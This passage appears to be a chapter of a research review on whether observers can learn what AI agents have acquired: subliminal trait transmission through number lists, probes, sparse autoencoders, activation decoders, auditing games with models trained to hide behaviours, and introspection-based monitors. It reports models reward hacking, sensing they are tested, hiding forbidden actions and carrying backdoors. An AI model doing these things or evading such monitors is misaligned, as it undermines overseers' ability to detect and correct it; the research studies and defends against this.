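The preference may also appear only under certain conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned a student model, Qwen, on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. Throughout training, the student's instructions identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers, compared with only 1% under its usual instructions, which identify it as Qwen. An observer who tested the student only with its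 usual instructions would have concluded that it had not learned the preference.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of low-rank adapters. Later results with more data show that it can occur without adapters, but its dependence on context is still a problem for anyone testing a student.

### Skills and conditional rules

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short instruction could also produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated behaviour could spread in the same way.

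Researchers trained a teacher model to count letters, such as how many times "e" appears in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers removed anything related to spelling or counting letters. A student model trained on these answers improved from 27% to 44% on the counting task, or to 60% when the researchers trained only certain parts of both models. For the version that reached 44%, they also trained a comparison student on answers to the same requests from a model that hadn't been trained to count letters. It scored 27%, so the improvement came from something in how the trained teacher answered.

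Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student learned from number lists that contained no names or French, yet it answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. The researchers had also given the student the teacher's probabilities for the most likely alternatives at each point, so a record of only the text would have left out part of what it learned from.

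### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference spread only between models with the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same network can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. In a different network, the shift that best reproduces the numbers may be unrelated to cats.

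*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how similar a teacher and student model have to be for the student to pick up the teacher's preference for an animal from numbers the teacher generated. The experiments used small Pythia models with the same design and training text, but different starting weights or a different order of training data. For comparison, control students trained on numbers from teachers without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

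| Starting weights | Order of training data | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same | Different | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different | Same | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different | Different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference. Even with the same starting weights, training on the data in a different order reduced the typical increase from 35 points to 6. How much the same list of numbers affects an agent can therefore depend heavily on its earlier training.

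Tang and colleagues also found an error in the public record of these models. Some versions that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so the team had to train replacements.

### How the ability develops

To find out when models become capable of subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues used copies of Pythia saved at different points in its original 143,000-step training. They gave each copy a favourite animal, had it write numbers and trained another copy from the same point on those numbers. Subliminal learning was weak in the early copies and then rose sharply, at a different time in each version of the model. The early copies that wrote the numbers already had very strong preferences, so a lack of preference could not explain the weak effect.

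The researchers then paired 13 copies saved during training as teachers and students, in all 169 combinations. Late teachers generally had more effect than early ones on the same student, and late students generally learned more from the same teacher. But the abilities to teach and to learn did not always develop together. The copy saved at step 85,000 was a fairly good teacher, and its numbers influenced later students more than they influenced a student from step 85,000.

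A simple formula described the results well:

strength of the effect ≈ teacher's ability to transmit × student's ability to acquire

Multiplying the teacher's transmitting ability by the student's acquiring ability, with a correction for how close together the two copies were in training, explained about 95–98% of the variation between combinations. If the teacher's ability is 0.8 and the student's is 0.1, the effect is only 0.08, and it would be the same if the two figures were swapped. A test with a single pair therefore can't show which ability is low.

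In a separate experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The ability to transmit a preference appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire one appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. These results support Biderman's case for studying training as it happens, because the finished model has both abilities and shows no sign that they appeared at different times.

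Tang and colleagues also found that two teachers can have similarly strong preferences but pass them on to different degrees. They trained some teachers to love bears using documents that included statements of this preference. Putting the statements at the start of each document instead of the end produced a teacher that liked bears about as much but influenced its students much less. Asking the teachers about bears would not have revealed this difference. It must be somewhere in their weights, so it doesn't contradict the claim that state is enough for prediction. But an observer who didn't know how the teachers had learned would have little reason to look for it.

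### Reading the data through the model

The numbers must contain some trace of the teacher's preference that a reader can't see. In Pythia, much of this trace lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher began its answers with it. The new lists had no meaningful order, but they still produced 40–92% of the original effect. In OLMo, another family of models, they produced only 5–36%, so more of the trace there probably lies in the order of the numbers.

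A biased teacher doesn't even have to write the data. Feng and colleagues describe a method that selects examples from an existing collection, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. It gives each example a score:

score = increase in log-probability of the preferred answer − increase in log-probability of the rejected answer

Suppose that telling a model it loves owls raises the log-probability of an example's preferred answer by 0.3 and that of its rejected answer by 0.1. The example's score is the difference, 0.2. Training a student on the examples with the highest scores can make it favour owls, even if people wrote every answer for unrelated reasons, because the preference comes entirely from the choice of examples.

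An observer could use a similar calculation to look for hidden preferences. If telling a model to love owls makes it more likely to write a set of training data, that data may push a student model towards owls. The observer would need access to a suitable model and would have to think of testing for owls. Questioning the trained student is easier, but one question may not be enough. Many of Feng's student models named "Qwen" as their favourite animal, yet still mentioned the teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions.

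## Does access to an agent's internals settle the explanation?

A student model that picks up a preference for cats from lists of numbers must carry that preference somewhere in its weights, even if nobody can see it in the training data. An observer with access to the weights could look for it there, but they are a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have several tools for translating a network's numbers into something a person can understand, and each tool supports a different kind of claim. Most of these tools analyse the network's activations, the numbers it produces as it processes an input.

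### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one chosen property from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher:

1. collects inputs with and without the property, such as sentences that do and don't contain a negation;
2. runs the network on them and records its activations at one layer;
3. trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone;
4. tests it on new inputs.

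The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A positive score means the property is present. For the two learners in the earlier example, a probe could be the value of A minus 0.5. The early winner scores 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, and the late winner scores +0.125. The sign shows whether the last payoff was 0 or 1.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. If the learner also kept a count of its tries that had no effect on its choices, a probe could still read the count perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to compile a rich catalogue of information present in activations. It warns that researchers must be careful about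 what they conclude from the presence of that information. To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes too.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that an internal signal is present. Models sometimes reward hack, which means they earn a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it. Someone who only wants to catch cheating needs the signal to be reliable, but it doesn't have to help cause the cheating.

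### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. One alternative is to examine the network's neurons one by one, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

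A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations:

1. It takes an activation and converts it into a longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero.
2. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adding up the results.
3. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation while penalising the use of many features at once.
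4. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and gives it a name.

In a common version, training minimises

‖activation − rebuilt activation‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. An autoencoder with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild both with that one feature at a strength of 5.

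A good autoencoder is evidence that a small number of features can summarise each activation. A feature may still be misnamed, because the inputs that activate it most strongly may have more than one thing in common. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to strengthen or delete it and see what happens.

### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the language model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reproduction as close to the original as possible.

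This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. A false description could work just as well if both copies used it consistently. For example, the writer might mention Paris whenever the model was processing a French recipe, and the reader could learn to turn "Paris" back into the right activation. Both copies start out using words with their ordinary meanings, which probably makes such private codes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

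Even so, in tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. They included facts about users, such as their occupation, that one could infer from the conversation. Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Some descriptions indicated that the model had identified its situation as a test, although its output did not mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks are necessary because a description alone supports only a hypothesis about what an activation encodes.

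Simpler decoders also invent content. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that translates activations into single words, partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results and filtering out spurious words. Even an accurate description can mislead about causes, as it did with Gemma and the channel "xqc".

### Traces of past training

In a simple enough agent, the internal state can contain the whole history. The early winner's value for A, 0.375, is 0.011 in binary. The digits after the point are the agent's latest payoff (0), its earlier payoff (1) and a final 1 left over from the starting value of 0.5. The late winner's 0.625 is 0.101, which gives the same payoffs in the opposite order. This works for any number of payoffs of 0 or 1, because each update moves the older digits one place to the right. Rounding the value erases the oldest payoffs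 first.

Reading a history in this way requires knowing the learning rule and the starting value exactly. Nobody can run a large language model's training backwards from its weights, but some training leaves traces that are easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning. They gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and calculated

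trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five words or word fragments. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the traces to be uninformative. But when the researchers translated them into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

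The researchers also added a magnified copy of the trace to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. One model was a cat-loving student from the subliminal-learning experiments, and the words decoded from its trace included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues measured how useful the traces are by asking an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what 33 models had learned from fine-tuning. The agent could send prompts to both versions of each model.

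| What the agent had | Broadly right | Mostly right in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No traces, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

"Broadly right" is a lenient standard. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, identifying the topic was enough to meet it. But the standard was the same with and without the traces, so the traces did help.

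The agent concluded that the researchers had fine-tuned the cat-loving student model on content about cats and pets. This answer received full marks because the agent was graded only on whether it identified the preference. But the training data consisted entirely of numbers, so the answer was wrong about how the model was trained. The agent identified the effect of the training from the trace, but it guessed what the data contained.

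Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can do better by keeping that subject constantly active. In support of this, they found that removing the trace made models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text.

The traces weakened considerably when the researchers added one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. Training a model for general conversation, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

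The method therefore works best for an agent with one dominant and repetitive experience. An agent whose weights have changed through months of varied work would probably be much harder to read. Better tools may help somewhat. According to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme, a later method called Diff Mining identified more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted in models, without testing for any particular bias.

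### Looking for a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues (2025) set up a game in which teams with different access to the model looked for a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adopted some of that game's techniques for a much larger test with 56 models.

Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and the other half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods.

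The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always talk to the target model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and an audit counted as a success if any was right. The table gives the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for all the models together.

| Additional tool | Reads or changes internals? | Success rate |
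|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer that has already begun | No | 51.6% |
| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a varied set of prompts written by a separate language model. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary conversation.

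The researchers tested five internal tools, including a sparse autoencoder and a decoder that turns activations into text. These tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that learned from conversations. On harder targets, tools that had helped elsewhere often lowered the success rate.

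This pattern is consistent with what Minder and colleagues found. The documents were all about the hidden behaviour, but half of the training conversations were ordinary, which may have weakened any trace. The two groups of models also differed in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

An audit can fail even when the internals contain evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave accurate clues that the investigator failed to use. It sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't distinguish the clues from noise, or didn't turn them into a hypothesis. The internal tools also examined only the finished model, whereas Minder's agent could compare a fine-tuned model with its earlier version. In another automated test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators did better with their text descriptions than without them. Some succeeded even without access to the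 target's training data.

*Pando* (2026) points out that internal tools may seem to help when the observer could have got the same information by asking better questions. To control for this, its researchers gave every method the same record of questions and answers. They trained models to follow simple decision rules and varied whether the models explained their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. Internal access is therefore most worth testing on models that explain themselves badly or not at all.

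All these models acquired their behaviour through deliberate and usually narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues note that results can depend heavily on the details of that training, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Internal tools did not help in their own study of natural behaviour.

### What an agent stores and what it uses

An observer can usually read an agent's stored memory without these tools. An observer who finds "has a pollen allergy" in an assistant's memory may expect the assistant to consider the allergy when planning a picnic. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether such expectations are justified.

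They used 1,000 preferences and facts about 50 invented users. For each one, they gave the agent conversations that contained the information and then two tests in separate sessions:

- In the Know test, the user asks directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?"
- In the Act test, the user asks for something that the information should affect, such as a place for a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

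A language model judged the answers. Without the conversations, the models answered fewer than 3% of the Know questions correctly, so guessing can't explain their success. The main measure is

utilisation rate = items that pass both tests ÷ items that pass the Know test

The best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full conversations in its context, acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3%, or 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts individual facts from conversations. Rates were lowest for medical information and next lowest for information about emotional problems and therapy, even though the systems recalled that information especially well.

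The Act test may exaggerate the gap somewhat. An answer passes only if it takes the information into account better than the same model's answer without any memory, so an agent could fail because the model's usual advice already suited the user. But each fact appeared in one passage with little competing information, and Feng, Ma and Chersoni expect the gap to be wider in real use.

They also investigated 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 recalled the information but did not act on it. They put the original conversation into the agent's context and repeated the Act test. If the agent passed, they attributed the original failure to retrieval, because the memory system had not supplied the relevant conversation. If it still failed, they told it the fact directly. Passing then meant that the agent had not understood the conversation, while failing again meant that it could not apply a fact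 it had been given.

| How the user had revealed the information | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied it | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All cases | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

An observer who reads the whole memory can therefore misjudge what is guiding the agent. In the formula for a language-model agent's policy, actions depend on *retrieved* memory, and a request for a picnic spot may not retrieve a note about pollen. An observer could detect these failures by reading what the system retrieved for that decision. The other 69% of failures occurred even though the right conversation was in the context, so explaining them requires knowing how the model processes what it reads.

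### Several accounts of one network

Even with complete access to an agent's internals, more than one explanation may fit. Suppose an observer inspects the early winner's internals and finds the value of A and a record of the last payoff. The agent may be comparing values, or it may be following the cruder rule, which uses only the last payoff.

Internal access is an advantage here. The observer can copy the learner, change the value of A to 0.6, leave the record of the last payoff at 0, and see what the copy chooses. If it picks A, the first explanation is right. Someone who could only watch would have to wait for a situation in which the explanations imply different choices.

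Other accounts can't be distinguished by changing the agent's internal state. We can describe the early winner's state by the values of A and B, 0.375 and 0.5, or by their sum and difference, 0.875 and −0.125. In the first description the learner compares two numbers, and in the second it checks whether a single number is negative. Every change to the state changes both descriptions, and both predict the same choice. Choosing between them is as harmless as choosing between miles and kilometres, but in a large network the choice determines which features researchers name and study.

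The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues list the instability of features across random seeds among the method's known problems. For example, if a network uses three equally common and equally strong features but the autoencoder has room for only two, any two leave the same error, so the random starting weights may decide which ones it learns. An observer could then mistake a difference between autoencoders for a difference between agents. The features also depend on the autoencoder's size. A small one may describe a red square as "red" plus "square", while a larger one has a single feature for red squares.

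Some researchers want to return to studying neurons, which are already part of the network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the confusing neurons in an early image network resulted mostly from its architecture rather than superposition, and that weak tools made them look worse. In networks with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

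Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found something similar in a language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its main processing layers increased its loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

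If these findings hold for other models, observers will have less need to rely on an autoencoder's arbitrary choices, but they will still need to make some choices of their own. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what one counts as a single concept. The observer's frame of reference therefore affects descriptions of both an agent's internals and its behaviour.

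### From complete accounts to particular questions

Leading research teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It used to aim to fully understand networks' mechanisms, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

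One reason for the change is that behaviour and written reasoning are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An observer who can't look inside such a model will miss more of what leads to its decisions.

Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough for the most serious failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. They discuss how to combine mechanistic and behavioural evidence, and list false confidence based on partial understanding as one risk of examining an agent's internals.

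Anthropic has investigated incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, or which parts of its context led to the decision. An investigator with access to the model's internals can answer these questions without knowing what every neuron does. For example, if a decoder's output suggests that an error message prompted a cover-up, the investigator can rerun a copy of the agent without the message and see whether it still hides what it did.

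## Does an agent know anything about itself that an observer cannot learn?

An investigator who wants to know why an agent hid a forbidden action can experiment on a copy or ask the agent. Its answer may be true and still add nothing, because someone who had read the same transcript might have guessed it. The agent's reports are a separate source of evidence only if the agent has privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use but an equally informed outsider cannot.

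For example, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, whereas other people have to infer it from your expression or what you tell them.

### Testing a model against an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test for privileged access in language models:

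1. Give a model many prompts and record its answers.
2. Train the model to predict facts about those answers, such as their second character, without writing the answers out.
3. Train a different model, the outsider, on the same facts about the first model.
4. Ask both about prompts that neither has trained on.

Because both models have learned from the same facts, any advantage for the first must come from something other than those facts. But it might just be better at this kind of task, so the test should also be run with the models' roles swapped. The table shows how often Llama 70B and GPT-4o were right about themselves and about each other.

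| Model making the prediction | About Llama 70B | About GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. More training data did not close the gap, because the other model's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour with further training, then asked it to predict its own behaviour again. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that was just repeating memorised facts about itself would have matched the old behaviour better.

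One explanation for how a model predicts its own output is self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its answer to "What is the capital of France?", a model can work out internally that it would say "Paris" and report "a". This takes very little self-knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, object that such a test shows only whether a model can predict its output, not whether it can report what led to that output.

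The advantage also disappeared on some questions. Models did badly at predicting features of long answers. On whether the model would give in to a user's opinion, the model scored 74.5% and the outsider 76.5%. In the online discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers agreed that self-simulation might explain the result and said it was easy to find experiments where models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

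### Does the advantage come from similarity?

A model could pass the test without any special information about itself. Suppose one model writes British English and another American English, and each predicts that every model writes as it does. The British model will predict its own spelling better than the American model predicts the British model's spelling, but any other model that writes British English would do just as well.

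Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with near-twins as well as with very different models. They tested 21 open models, some of which had the same design and training but different random seeds. They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

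stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

The direct preference depends on how likely the model is to write each sentence. The stated preference comes from asking the model whether sentence 1 or sentence 2 is better, with the sentences shown in both orders. If a model is ten times as likely to write sentence 1, its direct preference is ln(10), or about 2.3. If it answers "1" with 80% probability and "2" with 20%, its stated preference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

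If a model has privileged access to itself, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than its twin's. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, although stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. They found the same when the models chose between two possible next words, even in nonsense sentences with no right answer.

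The twins are a better control than Binder's, but an advantage would have been hard to detect in this test. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues also did not train the models to predict themselves, and Binder's models needed that training to do so well. They accept that larger or commercial models might give a different result.

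### Guessing the temperature

A language model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely word, while at a high temperature it often picks unlikely ones. Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. It appeared to answer correctly, which they counted as a simple kind of introspection.

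Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Someone who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever has learned something about themselves, but anyone else could have learned it the same way.

They repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for sentences about imaginary creatures than for those about elephants.

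The researchers then showed each model sentences that it or another model had written at clearly high or clearly low temperatures, along with the prompt. Models were no better at judging a sentence they had just written than other models were, and none did better than guessing.

This is good evidence that the models were judging by the style of the text. But temperature is especially hard for a model to report, because it takes effect only after the network has calculated how likely each word is. The network can detect it only through the words the program then picks, so we can learn little about states inside the network from a model failing this test.

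### Describing preferences learned from examples

Some models can describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions. The examples never stated that the choices were risky, but the models could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking without seeing the examples again. Models trained to write insecure computer code also described their code as insecure.

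Some of the models in *Tell me about yourself* had a backdoor, meaning that they behaved unusually only when a certain trigger appeared. The paper reports that models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but couldn't state the trigger by default.

A model might describe itself correctly by association. If people on the internet who post insecure code also tend to describe it as dangerous, training a model to write such code could make it more likely to describe the code that way too. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest this as a possible explanation of Betley's results.

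Plunkett and colleagues made this explanation much less likely by using random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score:

score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + … + weight₅ × feature₅

For example, Macbeth might give size a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −50. With features measured from 0 to 1, a flat with a size of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.8 would score 72 − 40 = 32. A flat with a size of 0.5 and a ceiling height of 0.1 would score 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth would choose the smaller flat. A model could not have learned from text on the internet that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings.

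The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data never included the weights. The researchers then used a new set of choices to work out which weights the models were using, and separately asked the models to state them. The table shows the correlation between the stated weights and those inferred from the choices, where 1 would be a perfect match.

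| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at stating other decision-makers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Practice also helped with 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not taught, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation in studies of people is about 0.80.

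These models had learned something about their own decisions that nobody had told them. But this is not evidence of privileged access, because the study did not compare them with an outside observer. The researchers calculated the correct answers by fitting a standard statistical model to the choices, so an observer who saw those choices could do the same and get a correlation of 1 with those answers.

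Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately changed how the models choose for Macbeth and what they say about him. The models' statements would then be accurate without being based on the process that makes the choices.

### Answers that are visible in the input

Other researchers have asked models to report their internal activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two such studies in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and found that a simple probe given only the input did about as well as the models.

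One of those studies gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Its researchers measured how strongly the network favoured the true answer or the false one, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict which group each result fell into. The models were right 42–54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' probe was right 50–57% of the time, though it received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", as they were before the network processed them. The comparison isn't fair, because the probe could learn from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30, but it does show that one can predict the groups fairly well without information about the network's later activity.

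In the other study, the labels came from internal activity that tracked whether a sentence described something immoral, so a model could predict them by judging the sentences. When Singh and colleagues replaced these labels with ones that still came from internal activity but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

This objection doesn't apply to Betley's or Plunkett's experiments, whose prompts contain no clue to the learned preference. Singh and colleagues say that Plunkett's study has strong controls against this kind of inference.

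Aoki and colleagues found a similar problem with evidence that models can *control* their internal activity. A model that has to produce "moral" activity can do so by writing a sentence about helping someone. The researchers therefore made models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the models a score based on a probe of their activations, without telling them what it measured. In one set of tests, the probe's measure of positive sentiment rose whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, negative sentiment or nothing in particular. In some other tests, the score had an effect, but it was small and varied between models and datasets.

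### Noticing an injected thought

A more direct approach is to change a model's internal activity without changing its prompt. Researchers subtract the model's activations for neutral text from its activations for a concept, such as bread. They then add the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detects an injected "thought". Someone who reads only the prompt cannot tell whether one was injected.

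Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In 80 total trials without an injection, neither model reported one. When there was an injection, Qwen detected it between 4% and 54% of the time, depending on which layer the researchers changed. It named the right concept at most 14% of the time. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

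Even the detections need careful interpretation. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the more convincing layers, it also reported a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then make up the content.

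Singh and colleagues used prompts, rather than direct changes to activations, to push models towards a concept, and four open models often reported an injection anyway. The models may therefore be detecting any unusual state, whatever caused it. Singh and colleagues argue that full introspection requires a model to represent its own internal states, not just be affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high could be very accurate without representing its own states.

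### An observer with the same weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for privileged access. It adds a new role, the observer, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The model normally writes as an assistant, but in the observer role it uses the same weights to answer questions about the assistant.

The observer learned from about 50,000 examples. In half of them, it saw a user's request and predicted something about the assistant's response, such as its opening words. In the other half, the researchers had secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and the observer answered questions about the response.

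The researchers then tested the observer on five new tasks, most of which involve misbehaviour. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of the behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose a monitor gives two dishonest answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a dishonest answer with an honest one, and the dishonest answer has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

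To test for privileged access, the researchers also trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same examples. The table shows the best of three training runs for each outsider.

| What the monitor had to judge | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the assistant have answered differently without the user's opinion? | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
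| Did it give an answer it did not believe because the user had a harmful purpose? | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Is its next step in a coding task a form of cheating? | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| Did it falsely claim to be human or to have run some code? | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Would an irrelevant bet or reward shift its numerical estimate? | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Average | 0.907 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

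(The study's main text gives Inkling-Small an average of 0.684, which is higher than any in its detailed results.)

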